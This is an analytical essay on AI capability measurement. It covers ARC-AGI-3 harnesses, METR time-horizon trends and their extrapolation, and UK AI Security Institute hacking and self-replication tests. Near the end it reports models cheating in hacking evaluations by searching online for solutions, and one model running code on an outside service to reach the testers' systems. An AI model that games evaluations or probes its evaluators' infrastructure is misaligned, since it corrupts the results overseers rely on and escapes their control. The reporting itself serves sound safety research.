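Squaring makes the rise look steeper than it was, in the same way that all-or-nothing marking makes other abilities look sudden. A model that goes from ten times the human number of actions to twice that number has cut its actions by a factor of five, but its score has risen 25-fold. There was also a real change in kind. ARC Prize had expected that even a model that solved a game would need many more actions than a person. Instead it found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people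 do. With its provider's memory features switched on, Astra beat the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and used about half as many actions per level on average. (The median player is an easier standard than the second-best.)

Familiarity with the format could explain some of this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the game format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. ARC Prize attributed the model's lead to better logical reasoning. But Opus 5 gained far less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning, where it tied with two models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, which it had beaten on ARC-AGI-3. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar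 way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

The scores of other models also suggest that skill on one format transfers poorly to the next. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists similar gaps for models from DeepSeek and xAI. If the static grids in the first two tests had measured a general ability to handle novelty, these models should have made some progress in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The best models do well on all three tests, either because they have this general ability or because their developers also prepared them for the games.

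ARC Prize describes Astra's result as a noticeable step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games are small, with fixed rules and a definite end, and the same action always has the same effect. They are also expensive for a machine to play. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for what Infobae reports were 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished.

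By mid-November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2's score as 100.00%. It is now considering how to test AI for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

### The same model with two memories

Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 is either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company, sends the model each frame of the game and carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features keep the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarise the record when it gets too long.

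OpenAI had pressed for this change in July, after Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again at every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and summarising, both of which it uses in ChatGPT, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

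Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every customer if testers report them clearly. A forum critic had already compared the ban on harnesses to forbidding chain of thought on ARC-AGI-1 (*momom2's shortform*).

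| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026, public games, run by OpenAI) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 63.9% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79.3% | 97.7% |

These are close to ablations, experiments in which a researcher removes or changes one component and measures the effect. Both the model and the harness matter, but their shares of the gain depend on which is changed first. Going from Sol without the memory features to Astra with them adds about 87 points. Changing the harness first adds 25 points, and the new model then adds 62. Changing the model first adds 49 points, and the harness then adds 37. The harness therefore accounts for 29% to 43% of the gain. This is a rough estimate, because Sol played the public games, on which it does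 better, and Astra played the hidden ones.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did this too. It adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its score at maximum effort on the Standard harness. TNW takes this to mean that the scaffolding outperformed the reasoning, but the adapter contains no rules, maps or strategies for any game. It preserves what the model has worked out, so the result shows how much a model loses when it forgets its conclusions after each move.

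Other harnesses contribute much more. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a game the harness's makers knew, and 0% on one they didn't. The people who wrote the software had supplied the understanding. In OPINE-World, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, one agent plays while another writes, tests and rewrites a program that simulates the game, and the system uses that program to plan its moves. This system is harder to classify, because people decided that it should build and test a simulator but didn't give it the rules. OPINE-World's makers reported 78.4% on the public games on 1 July 2026, when no model had scored even 2% on the official harness. NVIDIA also claims that its own agent system raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

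By November, newer models on the minimal harness were scoring about as well as OPINE-World had in July, though on different games. The matter-of-time view predicts this result. If the elaborate software had supplied the ability, the newer models should have failed without it.

### Is the harness symbolic AI?

Marcus draws a different conclusion from the same systems. He has argued since long before ChatGPT that neural networks need the help of symbolic methods, a combination called neurosymbolic AI. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) argued that the leading models were quietly moving towards it, and Marcus (2026) called the use of harnesses "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years. In an interview published on 7 November 2026, he accused the companies of letting the public think that they still just make LLMs bigger, when by his account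 they have been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023.

Belle and Marcus (2026) argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that large models still struggle to reason reliably with symbols, and that hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods are the most promising route to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning. But Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Nature that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". His "bitter lesson" is that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

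Outsiders could examine Marcus's example, Claude Code, after its more than 500,000 lines of source code leaked on 31 March 2026. Researchers at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and University College London estimated that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around the basic agent loop (Infobae). This estimate doesn't measure how much of the work the model does.

It doesn't mean that, because the leaked code doesn't include the model. The model's abilities are in its parameters, which nobody writes as lines of code, so the count covers only the wrapper. Even within the wrapper, length is a poor guide to importance. A single line that runs the model's tests and returns the errors might determine whether a task succeeds, while thousands of lines might only draw menus on the screen.

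Removing a component shows how much it contributes. Infobae describes a case from August 2024, when OpenAI wanted a model to answer in an exact format every time. Training alone got it to 93%. Adding a programmed rule that blocked any token outside the format brought it to 100%, a gain of seven points regardless of how many lines of code the rule took. The closest thing to such a test for Claude Code happens when a new model arrives. Its creator, Boris Cherny, said in July that the developers delete instructions and code the new model no longer needs. He said that nearly all of what remains, apart from the visual interface, is security, permissions and automatic checks. Cherny is an interested party and his account includes no scores, but it suggests that the lasting part of the harness restrains the model more than it does the model's reasoning.

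Marcus is right that the products people use combine neural networks with ordinary programs, and that the programs help, but this isn't enough to vindicate him. At a World Science Festival event, one speaker called the harness (the code around the network) symbolic AI because it uses loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. But a loop has always picked each token and fed it back into the network, so by that standard every chatbot has been neurosymbolic from the start, and nobody denied that such systems would work.

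Astra's play counts against the interesting version of Marcus's claim, which is that people have to build the symbolic part because networks can't develop it. Astra invented a compact notation for the games, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. When ARC Prize let it run code in a more elaborate harness, it wrote its own maze solver, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against the game. All of this is symbolic reasoning of the kind Marcus says is necessary, and a neural network produced it. He could fairly answer that the code ran on a Python interpreter, which is itself a symbolic program that people built.

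He doesn't regard today's harnesses as the solution either. In November he called them patches and said that researchers have to start again from scratch. If so, the harnesses support at most his diagnosis of the problem. The rise from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months on an unchanged harness is also hard to attribute to software outside the model. Much of that rise could still be due to new training methods rather than size, so it doesn't refute his complaint that "scaling" is a misleading name for what the companies do.

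### Novelty and hazard

Failing these tests is poor evidence that a model is safe. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and many people could beat it at the games within minutes. Willison reports that the same model scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. In the week of the model's release, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An agent can be good at hacking and still fail unfamiliar puzzles, because an attacker doesn't need to solve new kinds of problems if the target's flaws are of a familiar kind.

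Passing these tests is more informative than failing them, but mostly about some hazards. An agent that has broken into an unfamiliar network, or is trying to keep itself running on rented machines, must explore its surroundings, work out how they behave, choose a goal and plan, as the games require. The claim that LLMs can't do these things in an unfamiliar setting was one of the better reasons to expect a limit, and it no longer holds for small, fixed worlds. But real networks have defenders who change the rules in response, and a wrong move may end the attempt. The games provide little evidence about whether a model knows the details needed for biological weapons or can diagnose a failed experiment from someone's description.

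High scores on the games have also coincided with high hazard ratings. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra at its Critical threshold for hacking, and at High for AI self-improvement and for biology and chemistry. This doesn't show that one caused the other, since the same training and computing power could have raised both.

The choice of harness matters in safety testing too. Two memory settings tripled Sol's score. Any customer could switch them on, but ARC Prize's expert testers had run Sol without them. If testers omitted such settings when measuring hacking or self-replication, they could report that a model falls well short of a threshold even though customers using the ordinary settings had a system much closer to it.

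## Trends in capability and how far they can be extended

A test score describes one model on one date. People who think dangerous capabilities are a matter of time rely more on how fast scores have risen, and on the assumption that the rise will continue. The oldest such trend is a fall in prediction error.

### Prediction error and computing power

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a network's prediction error to the resources its developer spends on training. For computing power $C$ it is a power law:

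$$L(C)=L_\infty+a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants, and $L_\infty$ is a floor, which exists because no model could predict every word of a text it has never seen. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI left out the floor and found an $\alpha$ of about 0.05. With that value, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power.

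The scaling law reveals little about particular abilities because the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any given skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on knowing how to exploit a certain kind of software flaw, and that the probability the model gives the right token in those cases rises from 1% to 90%. The model has nearly mastered the skill, but the average loss has fallen by only $\ln(90)/10{,}000$, or 0.00045, which is too small to notice in a total of about 2.

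Small changes in loss can also accompany large changes in ability. At the rate Kearns took from Epoch AI's data, training compute grows tenfold every 1.2 years, and Kaplan's exponent implies that loss falls 11% in that time. An ability that doubles every four months grows twelvefold over the same period. No theory connects the two numbers, so forecasters measure abilities directly.

### How METR builds a time horizon

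The best-known direct measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking the task for faults. Most of the tasks are programming, machine learning or security problems that a program can score.

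The model then attempts each task six times with a harness that METR has tuned on a separate set of tasks. Reviewers check for runs that gamed the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/H_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the task's length in human time, $P(t)$ is the chance that the model completes it, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t=H_{50}$ the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is where the curve passes 0.8, which works out at $H_{50}\times 4^{-1/\beta}$.

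Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, $\beta$ is 1, and the same curve gives horizons of about 50 minutes at 95% reliability and 10 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

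The choice of reliability threshold therefore matters a great deal. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a graph built on it does not measure reliable work. That objection is strong for an employer. An attacker can try again, but that helps only if failure is partly luck. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the last group.

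A 16-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long it would take a person. It doesn't mean that the model works unattended for 16 hours, as people often assume, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. The person used for comparison is new to the project, such as a freelancer, and takes longer than an employee who knows the code. A task counts as long only if nobody can split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than as a single thousand-hour task.

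### From four minutes to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the main steps up to Claude Opus 4.6. The last two rows of the table come from later measurements.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
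| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to chart) | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

Going from 4 minutes to 40 hours in 42 months is a 600-fold increase, or one doubling every four and a half months on average. The pace has probably risen. The original paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. He had thought much larger RL runs might produce a sudden leap in 2025, but he saw only somewhat faster progress.

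In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Using this set, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Two months later, it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered some recent horizons.

The newest points on the chart are the least certain. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and the best models now fail few. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours on the January task set unreliable. Marcus correctly points out that time horizons at the 80% success level are still well below that limit, which is a good reason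 to watch them.

The human side of the measurement is also unreliable. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes the very small and biased sample of testers and the unrealistic tasks. METR itself listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real ones: they involve no other agents, rarely require conserving a scarce resource, and seldom punish a mistake. The last difference matters for hazards because a single mistake can end a dangerous attempt, as when a burglar trips an alarm.

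ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much METR's results depend on its estimates of how long tasks take people. METR treats each time as exact, though some are based on few attempts and the average leaves out people who failed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

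That stability comes mostly from the logarithmic scale, on which an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the proportional error varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, which he couldn't test: METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and the true trend is steeper.

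### The November 2026 update

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The team included some tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier sets, and others that are open-ended.

The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times behind these figures are mostly estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a task just to be timed. If experts overestimate long tasks more than short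 ones, the trend will look steeper than it is.

The models did worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations that its researchers might use, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also fell short of people at rating philosophical arguments.

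METR had been moving towards such tasks for some months. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days and tested it on only five tasks. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

The results on judgment show progress. Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than real usefulness, since METR's staff would not have used any of the designs. The tasks are too few and the grades too coarse to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR said tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects their trends to stay hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative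 tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

The update shows that progress on long technical tasks has continued, so those who expected it to stall by now were wrong. The results don't show that good judgment improves as fast as skill at checkable work, though they don't rule it out.

### Other measures of the same trend

METR's chart mainly covers software tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth in the length of tasks AI could complete, but the lengths themselves differed widely between fields. Much of the data was less robust than METR's own. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

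The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader, combining results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Its published scores are about 126 for GPT-4, 142 for o1, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the leading score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results that were not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributes that acceleration to reasoning models.

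*AI in 2025* describes the index as rising in a straight line and the software horizon as rising exponentially. The difference is mostly one of scale, because equal gains on the index correspond to equal multiples of the horizon. Naam's rule of thumb is that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would be 3.4 doublings, enough to turn a horizon of three and a half hours into one of about 37, close to the reported working week.

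The agreement is reassuring, but the two measures are not independent. The rule was fitted to models that METR had tested, and both measures depend heavily on questions with checkable answers. *AI in 2025* also mentions a third measure, ADeLe, on which growth may have slowed from very fast to linear since o1.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, tracks hacking ability separately. Its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of security task that models complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since reasoning models appeared, according to a passage quoted by the news aggregator PulseAugur. The institute's May post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability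 advancing?* reported that its newest results were above that trend, so the doubling time may be shorter than 4.7 months. The same post put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months.

### Extending the line

If a horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $m$ months it is

$$H(m)=H_0\times 2^{m/d}.$$

Starting from the 16 hours of Claude Mythos Preview, the published doubling times lead to very different places.

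| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (original trend since 2019) | 52 hours | 172 hours |
| 4 months | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 161 hours | 1,600 hours |
| 89 days (trend since 2024, January 2026) | 275 hours | 4,700 hours |

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. So the second column runs from roughly one to seven weeks, and the third from a month to more than two years. All four rates came from the same organisation's data within two years.

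Two recent models allow a partial check of these trends. METR put the time horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about six months later. Starting from 16 hours, a seven-month doubling time predicts 29 hours by Astra's release, a four-month doubling time predicts 45, and an 89-day doubling time predicts 66. The figure reported for Astra, a working week of about 40 hours, is closest to the four-month prediction. This is weak evidence, because 16 hours was a lower bound, so the true growth could have been slower, and the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

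In 2025, METR's work suggested that models might do month-long tasks by 2030, as Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) reported from an interview with Megan Kinniment, who co-wrote the original paper. From 40 hours in September 2026, a model needs about two more doublings to reach 167 hours, or a month of work. That would take about eight months at the recent pace and 14 at the old one, so models would reach that length before 2030 even at the slower pace.

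Models may already do more on well-specified work than their time horizons indicate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, jobs that would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. The essay also expresses doubt that METR could keep making software tasks hard enough to measure the best agents through the end of 2026.

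### Why a trend cannot rule out a ceiling

No exponential growth continues forever. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. An architectural limit on the length of task that an LLM can manage would probably produce this kind of curve, and the limit would be almost impossible to detect until late in the curve.

Let $x$ be the value that an exponential predicts, and $K$ the ceiling. The usual S-shaped curve, the logistic, that matches this exponential in its early stages is

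$$y=\frac{x}{1+x/K}.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\frac{x-y}{x}=\frac{y}{K}.$$

The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below the exponential it initially follows always equals the percentage of its maximum it has reached. The curve therefore stays within 10% of the exponential until it reaches a tenth of its maximum. At half its maximum, it is 50% below the exponential, which is a delay of only one doubling time.

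Suppose that the time horizon of LLMs follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 400 hours, or ten working weeks, and doubles every four months in the early stages. When the S-curve is at 40 hours, the present level, an exponential with the same early growth is at 44. A year later the exponential is at 356 hours and the S-curve is at 188. After two years the exponential is above 2,800 hours, while the S-curve is at 351 and nearly flat. Today's difference of 4 hours is far too small to detect when the measurements have intervals as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, whose upper end was 13 times its lower end.

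METR gives much the same reason for not fitting an S-curve. It has seen no slowing, and with only the left side of the curve available, small changes in the data move the estimated ceiling wildly. The data are therefore consistent with a ceiling at 400 hours, one at 400,000 hours or none at all, but they do rule out low ceilings. For example, the belief in 2024 that the transformer could never manage a task longer than an hour has proved wrong for this kind of task, and each new doubling rules out a higher ceiling.

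A trend can also consist of several S-curves, one after another. Pretraining on more text drove much of the early progress, and then RL and longer chains of thought took over. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, say that year's gains came largely without bigger training runs, and they take this as a sign that developers have more techniques to find. That inference is reasonable but optimistic, because the next technique has to arrive before the last one stops producing gains. Growth could equally accelerate. METR estimates that AI has already helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, and if that effect grows, doubling times will shorten.

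### What could stop the growth

To justify expecting a ceiling on AI capabilities soon, someone has to identify what would run out, not just say that a ceiling is possible.

Kinniment named training data as one possible bottleneck. The supply of human text is finite, and pretraining already uses an enormous share of what is available. But the skills on METR's chart depend less and less on that supply. With reinforcement learning, developers can get more training material by inventing new programming problems. The 2025 gains that Bengio and colleagues describe were largest where answers are easy to verify, as one would expect if reinforcement learning were their main source. A shortage of human text has therefore not stopped progress in these areas, though it might in subjects where no program can check the answers.

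Electricity is a firmer limit, because computing power can't keep growing at its historical rate for long. Suppose that a training run draws 100 megawatts and that chips become twice as efficient every two years. If computing power grows tenfold every 1.2 years, then six years later the run draws about 1,250 gigawatts, over a third of the world's average electricity output. People would stop building the necessary power stations long before then, so growth in computing power should slow within several years unless chips improve much faster. How much the horizon's growth would slow as a result depends on how much of its past growth came from computing power and how much from better methods. The two are hard to separate because researchers use computing power to find better methods.

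The same reasoning applies to RL on a shorter timescale. While RL was a small part of the training budget, developers could multiply it many times without spending much more in total. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget. If RL's growing share of the budget caused the faster doubling since 2024, the speed-up was partly a one-off, and the doubling time should drift back towards seven months. The doubling time was still four months in late 2026, which is some evidence against an early return to the old rate but doesn't rule out a later one.

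The cost of running a model mainly determines who gets a capability first. It is unlikely to be a permanent limit, because the price of a fixed result has fallen sharply in the past, as it did on the ARC grids. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, and that the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more. Most businesses and most criminals couldn't afford that, but OpenAI, which pays its own costs rather than list prices, evidently can.

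The best candidate explanation is the lack of tasks with checkable answers. RL needs a signal of success, which for many kinds of work is vague or late. It may take years to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing. METR's November tests fit this explanation, as does its earlier finding that agents score much lower when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored by automatic tests.

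The most important question is whether AI performance on work of this kind only lags behind the benchmarks or is also improving more slowly. If both improve at the same rate, performance on this work will eventually reach the current benchmark level, however large the gap. Naam calculates that horizons in real research at OpenAI are 33 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. That is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. But he also finds that the gap has been widening, and if so, the delay can't be calculated this way. Proponents of both views can accept the present gap but disagree about how it is changing. So far, the only evidence on that is a few months of data from inside companies and two coarse grades from METR, given a year apart.

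This limit would also protect people more from some dangers than from others. Hacking is nearly ideal for RL because it gives immediate feedback, and the UK institute's figures show AI improving at it about as fast as at software work in general. Work on pathogens is much less suited to RL, and automated AI research is somewhere in between.

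## Tests built to detect dangerous capabilities

Designers of a dangerous-capability test start from a harm and work back to the skills that a person or an AI would need to cause it. The UK institute, for example, tracks the length of hacking tasks because someone might use a model to break into a real network. Most benchmark designers choose a skill, such as mathematics, without working out what harm it could do.

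### From a harm to a score

Tests for dangerous capabilities begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what that person already has and where an AI could help. For example, *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker with a general scientific education but no expertise and no laboratory, who can question a commercial chatbot for as long as they like.

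The designers then choose tasks that stand in for the difficult parts of causing the harm. For hacking, they can build a test network and let the model attack it. Nobody can build a harmless copy of a biological weapon, so tests for biological risks mostly measure knowledge of the underlying science or the quality of written answers.

In the next step, elicitation, testers give the model tools, a budget and several attempts. They often switch off its safeguards, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it.

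Finally, the developer compares the results with a capability threshold, which is usually written in words rather than as a number. OpenAI rates a model Critical, its highest level for hacking, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. No test score is equivalent to "many" or "hardened", so people at the company have to judge whether the evidence is enough.

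Jin and colleagues measured 12 commercial models' knowledge of chemical and biological hazards, their resistance to persistent attempts to get harmful answers, and the usability of any harmful answers they gave. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in resistance, which a single danger score would hide. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every company's line of models, and the harmful answers became no less usable. Jin and colleagues used an LLM to grade much of this. Its scores ranked the models in roughly the same order as three human experts did, but were about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale, so they trust the scores for comparing models but not for measuring absolute risk.

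### Hacking

The UK institute's simplest hacking tests are short tasks that each need one or two skills. On apprentice-level tasks, the best models' success rate rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task, which calls for up to ten years' experience, for the first time. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, so the set could no longer measure how good they were (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026).

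To measure longer attacks, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 in May. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

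The rise from three successes to six is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time by chance. The newer version's completion of the industrial attack is better evidence, because the earlier version had never completed it.

The institute concluded from the April result that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had gained access (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Failures on these ranges are also hard to interpret, because the test can't show whether a model lacks the hacking skills or has them but loses track of a long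 plan (The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*). Only the second kind of failure would support the argument that LLMs can't plan.

On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. It had spent five months building the range with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed it. The network belongs to a fictional research company and has many of the protections a careful company would use. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no route through it that the builders left deliberately. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

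GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and a fault in the institute's equipment cut short a twelfth (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

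The models received a goal and no further guidance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes the institute's account of how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It is hard to explain as recall of a known solution, because the range's builders did not know of one. The models probably drew on a great deal of published security research, as human experts do.

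The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, turned off one protective feature of Windows that didn't work well in the simulation, and used software without the latest security updates. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. Most real companies rely on cloud services, which the simulation lacked. The National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, since many are less secure than the simulation.

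Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The institute found that all five models in one set of hacking tests cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, The Decoder reports. Some searched the internet for solutions. During a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, one ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. A score from a run like that is weak evidence of whether the model can do the task, though the attempt is evidence of hacking ability. The institute ran Zero Energy with no internet connection, so models could not look up the answer online.

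The institute's own test results therefore contradict the strong version of the view that current architectures can't produce dangerous hacking capabilities. A sceptic can still argue that a live security team would have stopped the models, but that argument concerns defenders rather than a limit on what transformers can do.

### Self-replication

To avoid letting a model copy itself across the internet, the UK AI Security Institute tests the components of self-replication separately in controlled conditions. These include obtaining computing power, copying files to a new machine and keeping a program running there. The best models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, according to the institute's December 2025 trends report.

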